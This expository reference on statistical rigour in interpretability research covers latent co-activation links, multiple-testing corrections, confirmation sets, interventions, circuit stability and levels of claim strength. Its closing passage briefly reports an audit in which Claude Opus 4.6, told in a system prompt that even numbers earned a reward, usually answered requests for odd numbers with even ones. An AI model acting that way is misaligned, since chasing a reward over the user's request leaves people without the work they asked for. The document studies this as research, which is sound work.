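Even if every label is right, the choice of examples can create a striking link. The best-known case comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public embedding trained on Google News articles. To complete "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?", the usual method picks the word $d$ with the highest value of

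$$\cos(d,b) - \cos(d,a) + \cos(d,c)$$

Given "man", "king" and "woman", an analogy query on a word embedding returns "queen". Given "man", "computer programmer" and "woman", it returns "homemaker", and many people took this as proof that the embedding was sexist.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy code never returns one of the three input words. It therefore could not produce "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to computer programmer", whatever the embedding had learned. They removed the restriction and reran the famous examples.

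| Query | Usual code | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

A second common formula gave the same six answers. A third formula, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed to find gendered pairs, still returned "nurse" for the second query and "schoolteacher" for the third.

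The new answers do not show that the embedding is unbiased. On a standard test of analogies with known answers, allowing input words as answers reduced the usual method's accuracy from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because it returned the second input word, for example completing "man is to king as woman is to" with "king".

This follows from the formula. If "computer programmer" is equally close to "man" and "woman", it scores 1, because its cosine with itself is 1 and the other two terms cancel. A word with a cosine of 0.5 to "computer programmer" that is 0.2 closer to "woman" than to "man" scores 0.7, so it can win only if the code excludes "computer programmer" as an answer. The score also combines similarity to "computer programmer" with relative closeness to "woman", so a gender-neutral word with a cosine of 0.75 to "computer programmer" would beat it.

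Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, conclude that the homemaker analogy is due to word similarity rather than social bias. "Homemaker" does lean female by another measure, since it came first when Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from "she" to "he". But the analogy alone can't separate the two influences.

Researchers also chose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. Some of the paper's examples had appeared in the opening speech of a major conference. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed their queries, yet they still found answers that seemed to confirm the expected stereotypes. In the second version, three of the six reported answers were in the top ten but not ranked first. When Nissim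 and colleagues tried to reproduce the third version, one reported answer had an average rank of 7,172. Manzini and colleagues didn't make clear which formula they had used, so the answers may have ranked differently in their analysis.

The answer also depended on the settings. Nissim and colleagues ran "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with the third formula, using seven vocabulary sizes and five values of a similarity threshold. Of the 35 combinations, 16 gave "gynecologist", seven "nurse", four "nurse midwife", three "doctors", three "woman" and two "midwife". The answer "gynecologist" is itself ambiguous, because it may reflect who the patients are. The usual formula, with input words allowed, completes "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" with "veterinarian".

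Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings do contain human biases. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They don't argue that embeddings are free of bias, but they consider it unproven that the usual measures pick up stereotypes from the training text. One of the main sources of evidence for bias is an association test by Caliskan and colleagues (2017), which compares a word $w$ with two sets of words, $X$ and $Y$, such as female and male terms:

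$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\cos(w,x) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\cos(w,y)$$

This method does not require the code to return a single word, so the results do not depend on which answers the code excludes. Caliskan and colleagues also compared their results with the shares of men and women in different jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States, who agreed that the embedding's associations matched common gender stereotypes.

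The evidence is much weaker for individual words. Zhang and colleagues measured the gender bias of 320 professions with ten different word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". At most about a quarter of the professions, depending on the measure, leaned the same way for all ten pairs. By one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Each pair had only one word on each side, so larger sets may be more stable. A pattern across many words, checked against outside data, is therefore better evidence than any single analogy.

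The filter that finds striking links works a little like the rule against input words. It returns only links between concepts that seem unrelated, even if the model's strongest links are all ordinary. A researcher who reports such a link should also report its rank before filtering and the links that ranked above it.

### Rules for labels and examples

Blind relabelling is the most direct protection against bad labels. Two people or language models each write a new label for both latents, without seeing the old labels or knowing which latents are linked. They should also label some latents from ordinary links, so that they can't guess which ones matter. The researcher then recalculates the label similarity and keeps the link only if the two latents still seem unrelated under both sets of new labels. The researcher has to fix this rule in advance, because otherwise they could keep relabelling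 until the link looked striking again.

Afterwards, someone else should look at both latents together and try to find a common factor like "John", using the tokens each latent promotes as well as the texts that activate it. This step can't be blind, but new prompts can test any factor that person finds. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between 0.39 and 1.70 US dollars per latent, so 100 striking links, with 200 latents to label once each, would cost roughly 80 to 340 dollars.

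Labellers need examples from the whole range of activation, ideally from two datasets. EleutherAI divides activations into ten groups by strength and draws examples from each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also proposes guidelines for writing labels that fit a broader range of the texts that activate a feature.

The researcher should separately check the labels on a random sample of texts in which both latents are active, because the link depends on those texts. If both labels fit all of 20 such texts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. With 60 texts, the limit falls to about 5 per cent.

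Readers also need something to compare the chosen links with. A paper that discusses ten striking links can show ten more, drawn at random from all the striking links that passed the same test. It can also ask people to explain a mixture of striking links and random pairs of latents without telling them which is which. If they find equally convincing explanations for the random pairs, a convincing explanation of a striking link is not evidence for it. Templeton and colleagues published 1,000 randomly selected latents from each of their dictionaries. *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, a 2024 April Fools' post, parodied less careful practice by presenting supposedly random latents for perseverance, teamwork and predictions made by *The Simpsons*.

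Finally, researchers should state how they chose the example texts for each link. One reasonable rule is to show the five texts in which the weaker of the two activations is highest, then five drawn at random from all the texts in which both latents are active. The paper should also give the total number of such texts. The first five show the link at its clearest, and the random five show what it usually looks like. If researchers have to leave out a text, for instance because it contains personal details, they should say so and show the next one in order.

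## Confirming a link on fresh data and by intervention

A candidate link may survive a correction for multiple tests and have two sound labels, but the researcher chose it because it looked strong in one set of texts and one dictionary. To confirm it, the researcher needs to test it on texts not used to choose it, then in other dictionaries, and finally by changing the model or its input.

### Splitting the texts

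The researcher should hold out the confirmation data before the search begins, and should split the data by document, not by token. Suppose two unrelated latents happen to both be active on 40 tokens of the same document. A random split by token puts about 20 of those tokens in each half, so the coincidence seems to replicate. A split by document puts all 40 in one half, so the coincidence doesn't appear in the other.

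Copies of a document cause the same problem. If a text appears four times and each copy goes to a random half, there is a 7 in 8 chance that both halves get at least one. The researcher should remove near-duplicates before splitting the data, or keep all copies of a text in the same half.

Splitting data by source is stricter than splitting it by document. Pages from one website share menus and templates, so a link caused by a template will also appear in held-out pages from the same site. Holding out whole websites shows whether the link exists elsewhere. Splitting by document is enough for a claim about one collection, but a claim about a model also needs to be tested on new sources.

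For common latents, the confirmation set can be fairly small, because it is used to test only a few links. With ten links and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, about 1,200 documents give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 in the expected direction. A search of all 2.1 billion pairs would need about 5,700 documents for the same chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

Rare latents need more fresh documents. For example, two latents might each be active in 20 of 5,000 discovery documents, and both be active in six of them. Six is probably an overestimate, because the researcher picked the pair for its strong association. If the true average is three per 5,000 documents, a second set of that size has an 80 per cent chance of containing the at least two shared documents needed to pass. A set of 1,000 would usually contain none.

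### The written plan

Before opening the confirmation set, the researcher writes down every choice that could affect the result. Here is a plan for an invented link.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Latents | Numbers 12,804 ("bridges") and 40,177 ("apologies") in one named dictionary for layer 20 |
| Texts | 20,000 documents from websites not in the discovery set, without duplicates |
| Link measure | Phi by document, counting activations above 10 per cent of each latent's maximum in the discovery set |
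| Null | Shuffling within document source |
| Expected direction | Positive |
| Threshold | One-sided p of at most 0.005, because the plan covers ten links |
| Smallest strength of interest | Phi of 0.05 |
| Other dictionaries | Five new seeds, with a rule for matching latents |
| Intervention | Which latent to change, by how much, what to measure, and 199 matched random pairs |

The plan identifies the latents by number because their labels can change. It sets a minimum strength for the association because, with 20,000 documents, even a trivial one can have a tiny p-value. Preregistration has had mixed results in psychology, partly because many plans were vague, so exact cutoffs matter more than registration itself.

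A public timestamp proves when the researcher wrote the plan, but not that they hadn't already looked at the data. To address this, the researcher can use documents published after the plan or have someone else keep the confirmation set. The second option is especially useful if a coding agent does the analysis and could otherwise open the file at any time.

The researcher then calculates the link's strength using only the confirmation set and reports it with its uncertainty. Averaging it with the discovery result would exaggerate the link again, as a circular analysis does. If phi is 0.25 in the discovery set and 0.08 in the confirmation set, the researcher reports 0.08. If the result misses the threshold but its margin of error includes strengths large enough to matter, the test is inconclusive and the researcher needs more documents.

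### Why a confirmation set wears out

Researchers are often tempted to adjust their analysis after a failed test and try again on the same data. Each attempt reveals a little about the chance patterns in that data, and the next version of the analysis can be fitted to them.

This can happen quickly. In an extreme example, a researcher has 100 latents, all unrelated to "apologies" and to one another. The researcher checks only whether each latent's correlation with "apologies" in the confirmation set is positive or negative, then adds up the latents, reversing those with negative correlations, and tests the combined score on the same set.

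Each correlation is on average 0.8 standard errors from zero. After the reversals they all have the same sign, so they sum to about 80. If the signs had been chosen in advance, the sum would have a standard deviation of 10. The combined score is therefore about eight standard errors from zero, with a p-value below $10^{-14}$, even though every latent is noise. Correcting for the 101 tests would not remove this false positive, because the results of the first 100 selected the combined score from $2^{100}$ possible ones.

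*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) proposes a partial remedy for this problem. The researcher sends each question to a program instead of opening the confirmation set. If the discovery and confirmation results roughly agree, the program returns the discovery result. Otherwise it returns the confirmation result with random noise added. This reveals much less about the confirmation set, so the researcher can use it for many more questions, though not an unlimited number. For a study of ten links, it is simpler to open the set once and keep a third set for later ideas.

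### Retraining the dictionary

A link between two latents can hold in every new text and still depend on how one dictionary happened to divide up the model's activations. To check for this, the researcher retrains the dictionary with a different random seed and looks for the same two latents.

If a dictionary is retrained with a different seed, at least one of the linked latents will often be missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Only 30 per cent of the latents recurred between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B.

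Newer figures are higher but vary widely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another dictionary if the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and one in that dictionary was at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. They also trained dictionaries for other layers and models. In the table, "nearly all" means at least 95 per cent of the retrained dictionaries, and "almost none" means at most 5 per cent.

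| Model and layer | Latents per dictionary | Recur in nearly all | Recur in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 16,384 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 68% | 0.5% |

Longer training helped only up to a point, as about 8 per cent of latents in the main GPT-2 setting still recurred in almost no other dictionary after 10 billion tokens. The type of dictionary mattered more. With the ReLU design described at the start, under 1 per cent of latents were this unstable, but the dictionary explained less of the variation in the activations (83 to 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent).

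A link can recur only if both of its latents do. If each latent recurs 75 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both recur 56 per cent of the time. If each recurs 30 per cent of the time, both recur 9 per cent of the time.

Striking links may do worse than average, because unstable latents tend to activate rarely. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The labels of unstable latents also more often described spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". In a test of 100 labels, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy using the labels alone, so a researcher can get a rough warning before training anything.

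If one of the latents doesn't recur in another dictionary, the researcher should call the result inconclusive rather than treat the link as refuted. Unstable latents point in different directions in different dictionaries, but as a group they cover much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which shared just two dimensions. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred almost every time. The dictionaries had covered the right region but divided it differently. The researcher may therefore still be able to test a broader claim about the region.

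If both latents recur but the link between them disappears, that is evidence against the link. The researcher should first check that the matches are good, since two latent directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. The matched latents should also be active on mostly the same texts.

Checking whether latents recur can also reveal those that reflect nothing the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, though the latents' labels could still score well.

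### Other texts and other models

Testing a new dictionary on the old texts can't show whether the link holds in other texts, so the researcher also needs another collection that differs in whatever might explain the link. Books or transcripts would be a better choice than more web pages if the first collection came from the web. The link's strength may change simply because the latents are more or less common in the new collection, so the researcher should predict in the plan a direction and an excess over the null, not an identical phi.

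A claim about language models in general should be tested on other models, preferably from different developers. To find corresponding latents in two models, the researcher can run both on the same texts and match latents that are active in the same places. Decoder directions aren't comparable between models, because each model has its own activation space. The researcher should do this matching on the discovery set, so that the confirmation set stays fresh.

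### Changing one latent

Repetition can't remove a confound that is present every time, as the genetics example showed, but an intervention can.

Many striking links, including those that Jiang and colleagues found, are between two latents in the same layer. Intervening on one latent can't directly test such a link, because changing the output of layer 50 affects only later layers. If the researcher feeds the altered activations back into the dictionary, the second latent may well change, but only because its encoder direction overlaps with the first latent's decoder direction. The researcher therefore has to find a counterpart of the second latent in a later layer.

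For latents in different layers, the researcher changes the earlier one, $s$, and records the effect on the later one, $t$. The same change to $m$ matched random pairs shows how large an effect to expect from any latent of that kind:

$$\mathrm{excess}_{s \to t} = \Delta_{s \to t} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_{s_k \to t_k}$$

The effect on $t$ just meets the plan's threshold if it is larger than the effect in all 199 random pairs. It also helps to pair $s$ with random targets, to check whether $s$ disturbs everything downstream, and to pair $t$ with random sources, to check whether $t$ reacts to any disturbance.

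The researcher should try several strengths, such as switching $s$ off, halving it and doubling it. A real effect should usually change gradually and in the predicted direction. An effect that appears only at ten times the latent's normal maximum may reflect a state the model never enters on its own. The researcher should name one strength for the main test in the plan and report the results at every strength in the paper.

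Every test should also measure the model's output, because a change in $t$ may not affect it. A further measurement should cover an unrelated outcome, such as accuracy in arithmetic. If switching off "bridges" makes the model worse at everything, a drop in apologies is not evidence of a special link.

Some methods replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which changes the output even if no latent is edited. For these methods, the fair baseline is the output with the unedited reconstruction.

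### Countries, capitals and control groups

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) identified latents that were active together in Gemma 2 2B and then intervened on them. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of China is" and took the five most active latents at each token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, then dropped latents active on more than 1 per cent of a large collection of text. The remaining linked latents formed groups, some of which seemed to represent a country or a type of question.

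The links alone are weak evidence because, within a single short prompt, two latents that are active only on the same token have a correlation of exactly 1. The labels were also unreliable. Some groups for the word "beautiful" contained latents labeled as being about Scotland, and none of the groups for Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. Anyone who trusted the labels could have reported a striking link between beauty and Scotland.

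The interventions are much more convincing. When the researchers switched off the group for China and boosted the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
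| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The study has several useful controls. The researchers found the groups with one prompt format and tested them with another. They repeated the country task on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 92 to 97 per cent. They also measured unrelated outcomes. Switching off the country groups left accuracy at 100 per cent on verbs and lowered it to 93 per cent on translation. The verb groups were less specific, since switching them off reduced accuracy on country facts to 73 per cent.

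They also compared each country group with its single most influential latent, which succeeded in 75 to 83 per cent of attempts. This suggests that the whole group matters, but the group may also do better because it makes a bigger change than one latent. Testing random groups with the same number of latents, in the same layers and equally active, would separate the two explanations.

The success rates may be somewhat too high, because Deng and colleagues chose groups by hand and used different rules for different tasks. For verbs, they used a separate group for each prompt because that worked best. Choosing the rule on some countries and verbs and testing it on others would remove this doubt. Testing a link between two latents would also require measuring the second latent, not just the answer.

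### "I hope it is correct"

Researchers can also intervene on the input, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Jiang and colleagues did this for the link described earlier between mathematics in Tulu-3's training prompts and the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the responses.

The researchers had found the link in a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, but a language model that looked for correlations in the same sample missed it. Latents for lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts also co-occurred with "hope" in the responses. The researchers then compared parts of the dataset and identified five properties of a prompt that might trigger the phrase.

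The next step was to write new prompts that varied these properties. The questions were about mathematics or coding, at school or undergraduate level, with or without LaTeX. They had one part, several parts or a list, and featured a named character, an unnamed one or none. Tulu-3 produced the phrase most often when a question had several parts and a character, including some undergraduate coding questions. It did so less often for single-part questions without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never produced it.

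This is stronger evidence than a second sample of the training data would have been. In the training data, mathematics, lists and characters tend to appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. The new prompts varied them separately, although not in every combination. For example, no coding question used LaTeX, so the test can't show whether LaTeX triggers the phrase in coding questions.

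The comparison with Llama shows that not every similar model would produce this phrase. Tulu-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share a base model but differ in all their later training, so the comparison doesn't prove that Tulu-3 learned the phrase from these particular responses. Removing the phrase from the responses and retraining would test that directly.

The experiment supports the claim that certain prompts make Tulu-3 more likely to write a certain phrase. It doesn't show a link between two latents inside Tulu-3, because the latents came from the reader model, Llama 3.3 70B. A claim about Tulu-3's internal workings would need a dictionary for Tulu-3 and an intervention on it.

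Jiang and colleagues also looked for links between prompts and responses that had grown stronger over five generations of OpenAI models. Out of about 70 candidates, they picked one between role-play and poetic descriptions of nature, largely because it interested them. After relabelling the latent for poetic descriptions of nature, they predicted that newer models would more often describe objects as if they were alive. They tested this on 185 new role-play prompts and found that the behaviour did become more common, with GPT-5 showing it almost every time.

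Choosing the pair out of interest did no harm here, because the new prompts provided a separate test. But all 185 prompts were role-plays, so the increase might have nothing to do with role-play. Newer models may describe objects this way in any creative writing. A set of ordinary story prompts would show whether they do.

### How much circuits vary

A link that passes an intervention can still depend on the prompts and settings used to test it. The best evidence for this comes from research on circuits, sets of connections that together reproduce much of a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers find a circuit by estimating the effect of each connection and keeping the important ones.

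Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this process on resampled prompts for three tasks and three small models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Share of outputs that differ from the full model's |
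|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 per cent of their connections. Resampling is a harsh test because each sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of the originals.

Part of the variation is in the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical connection varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. Fast estimates based on gradients were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. A researcher testing one chosen link can average over many prompts. If the standard deviation is half the average effect, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5 per cent of that average. A circuit is less stable because small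 changes in the data can add or remove connections near the cutoff.

The settings can matter even more than the prompts. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two reasonable combinations of settings gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections, and the circuits had only three connections in common. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this measure of quality gave no reason to prefer either.

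Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its Jaccard index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at an intermediate strength, so a study that tried only that strength could easily mislead.

### Different circuits with the same function

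Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task in which a model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, varying only how common the words were. Five Pythia models, five sets of words and three repetitions gave 75 circuits. They chose the cutoff for each model on separate data, and every circuit outperformed 100 random ones of the same size.

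Circuits for equally common words overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequency. The gap in the Jaccard index was 0.013 to 0.032 and was statistically reliable in all five models. This gap does not by itself show that the models handle rare and common words differently.

To test whether the connections that appeared for only one set of words were specific to that set, Makou and colleagues added them to the core that all five sets shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which the connections were found and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other words was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on the original words, so the connections were useful for almost any words.

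The researchers also made sure that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models on an artificial task with two rules that used different components, and in that case the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Repeating the search was the best way to find which connections mattered. In the largest model, as few as 21 per cent of a circuit's connections recurred in all three repetitions for the same set of words. But in all except the smallest model, connections found for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the shared core and the full circuit. Méloux and colleagues had suggested that a stable core might exist despite the variation, and this result supports that idea for one simple task.

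These circuits connect whole components, such as attention heads, so links between latents may behave differently. The same test would still be useful. If a link appears only in legal texts, the researcher should also intervene on it in medical texts. A similar effect there would mean the link isn't specific to law.

### When several explanations fit

An intervention rules out only the explanations that predict a different result. Suppose a model's answer disappears when a researcher switches off latents A and B together. Four explanations fit this result, but they predict different results when only one latent is off.

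| Explanation | A and B off | Only A off | Only B off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer kept |
| Only B matters | Answer lost | Answer kept | Answer lost |
| The model needs both | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Either one is enough | Answer lost | Answer kept | Answer kept |

The last row describes redundant pathways, which are common in neural networks and which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. A researcher who switched off only A would see no change and might wrongly dismiss it. Another who left A on and switched off B would see the network still give the right answer, and might call A the whole mechanism. Someone else could claim the same about B with equally good evidence.

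Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study that listed every possible explanation for some tiny networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, many circuits had more than one valid interpretation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The variation between circuits in larger models is consistent with this, but Méloux and colleagues point out that it isn't proof, since some of the variation may come from too little data or rough estimates.

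The usual reply is that richer interventions narrow the choice. Switching off each latent separately, as well as both together, is enough to identify the right row in the table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends more targeted interventions to remedy overdetermination. For explanations based only on observing activations, it instead recommends allowing only simpler explanations.

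With 20 latents there are about a million ways to switch some of them off, and partial changes add many more. A researcher can't try them all, but can look for interventions where the remaining explanations predict different results. For a striking link, one explanation might be that "bridges" directly activates "apologies", and another that both respond to a latent for formal letters in an earlier layer. Switching off "bridges" while leaving "formal letters" active should weaken "apologies" under the first explanation but not the second. If no feasible experiment can distinguish the explanations, the researcher should report both.

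## What to report for each strength of claim

A surprising association can pass some of these tests and fail others, and a partial result is often still worth publishing. The researcher's claims about it should depend on which tests it passed. The five levels below are this reference's own proposal, based on the sources discussed so far, and nobody has yet tried them in practice.

### Five levels of claim

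The wording in the table is for an invented link between latents for bridges and apologies.

| Level | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead | A measured link, the number of pairs searched and the reason for picking this one | "This link ranked 14th among two billion pairs. We have not tested it." | A trivial cause, such as duplicate documents or a special token |
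| 2. Association in one dataset | A result that passes a suitable null and a correction for the whole search, with labels that survive blind relabelling | "In these 5,000 documents, the two latents are active together more often than the mix of sources predicts." | A third latent that explains the link, or a filter chosen after seeing the results |
| 3. Confirmed association | A planned test on documents from new sources, with the strength measured only there | "The association recurs in new documents, with a phi of 0.08." | A larger test that rules out any association strong enough to matter |
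| 4. Causal link in one model | An intervention on new prompts with a larger effect than in matched random pairs, and the same result in retrained dictionaries | "In this model, switching off 'bridges' weakens 'apologies' on prompts of this kind." | An equal effect from random latents, or an effect only at extreme strengths |
| 5. General link across models | Level 4 in several models from different developers, named before the test | "The link appeared in all five models we tested." | A similar model without the link |

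If the evidence for a finding's level fails, the finding drops to the highest level that the remaining evidence supports. For example, if random latents weaken "apologies" as much as the reported latent does, a level 4 link becomes a level 3 association.

The first three levels describe which latents are active on which texts. The sentence "the model connects bridges with apologies" is about the model's computation, so it needs level 4. A researcher cannot call a link "the mechanism" behind a behaviour at any level, because redundant pathways may produce the same behaviour.

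At level 2, if the correction controls only the false discovery rate, the researcher can write "we expect about 5 per cent of these links to be due to chance", but can't single out any one link without a stricter correction or new data.

At level 5, the wording includes the number of models tested because finding a link in a few models doesn't show that it holds generally. Even if the link appears in all five models tested, up to 45 per cent of similar models could lack it. That limit assumes the five are a random sample, so models that share a base model or training data provide weaker evidence.

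The table is written for links that are co-activations. A virtual weight doesn't depend on the text, so new documents can't confirm it. If the link is a virtual weight, levels 2 and 3 should require evidence that both latents are active on the same texts and that the weight affects the model's predictions there, in one collection for level 2 and in a second for level 3.

### What every report should state

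Whatever the level, readers need eight pieces of information to judge a link:

1. **Pairs searched**, counting every layer, dictionary and link measure the researcher tried.
2. **Filters**, in the order applied, with the number of pairs left after each and a note of which ones the researcher fixed in advance.
3. **The null**, and the explanations it leaves open.
4. **The error rate**, with the method of correction and the set of tests it covers.
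5. **Label checks**, including who relabelled the latents, what they could see and how many links failed.
6. **Failed attempts**, including analyses and interventions that a coding agent tried and abandoned.
7. **The rule for examples**, both for the links discussed and for the texts shown.
8. **Code and data**, including the dictionary and the p-values of all the pairs tested, so that others can apply a different correction.

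The order of the filters is easy to leave out of a report, but it can change the result completely, as in the earlier example where 90 per cent of the surprising links were false.

### Earlier proposals

Several recent papers propose standards for interpretability claims in general. The reporting workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the closest to the one in this report. Under that workflow, researchers should state what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the fit. They should then report the uncertainty, test the result against suitable nulls, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

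The workflow also includes checking how much the best explanation leaves unexplained, which is useful for links too. A phi of 0.08 means one latent accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other. However, the workflow doesn't include reporting how many candidates the researcher searched, and that number matters most for a striking link.

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) concentrates on causal links (level 4). It would require researchers to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, and to name the method that supports it. A separate section would list the assumptions, what would count against each one, and how the conclusions would change if it failed. For an intervention, one assumption is that the change doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. The last column of the table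 above serves a similar purpose.

Lin and Liu found no such section in any of ten well-known papers. They also report finding none in a larger sample of 30, but the coders read only those papers' abstracts and publication details, where a separate section could not appear. The result for the ten papers is therefore better evidence, although one person coded them and they were not chosen at random.

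*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of the wording with the strength of the method. It distinguishes three types of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a different activation would have changed the result in a particular case. Levels 1 to 3 are claims of the first type, and levels 4 and 5 are of the second. The paper's checklist has seven items, including the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out, and the models and tasks the claim applies to.

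Joshi and colleagues made this comparison for 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 per cent of them, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main sorting. When seven models, including Opus, repeated it with a fixed prompt, the figure ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

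The word "encodes" shows why the models disagreed. The sorting instructions put it among the strongest claims, but the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A wording standard therefore needs example sentences, as in the table, not just a list of approved verbs. Under the instructions, a hedge also does not lower a claim's type. That rule should apply here too, because "the model may connect bridges with apologies" still suggests a causal link, and readers tend to forget the "may".

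*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and where a claim receives a warning if one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The levels would need something like this to work, because the evidence that lowers a link's level will often come from someone else.

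One guideline against cherry-picking is to test a method on random or complete sets of data and to report the negative cases. A report of a surprising association should also state how large the search was.

Peer review is a different kind of evidence, because a peer-reviewed paper can contain only a lead and a blog post can contain a confirmed association. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, colours its citations by whether they have passed peer review, but warns that unreviewed work isn't necessarily less reliable.

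### How one laboratory supports its audit findings

Anthropic's audits of its own models show how researchers can support a surprising observation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, and some contain false statements about the prompt.

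*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment on the describing model's initial training, in which it learns from another model's guesses about what an activation might contain. When the researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements, the finished system rebuilt activations almost as accurately, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, but it shows that a good rebuilding score doesn't guarantee an accurate description.

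Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For a prompt that led to a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the right language and almost never named another foreign one.

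The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Finding them is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone, because the descriptions led to a prediction that could have been wrong. Removing the examples and retraining the model would directly test whether they caused the behaviour.

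Another case shows why a claim should state the conditions of its test. When the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 usually answered requests for an odd number with an even one. The researchers edited a description to mention a penalty instead of a reward and converted the edit into a change in the activations. This produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The researchers disclose that the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, and they call the setting a toy. The result therefore supports a causal claim about one prompt under particular settings.

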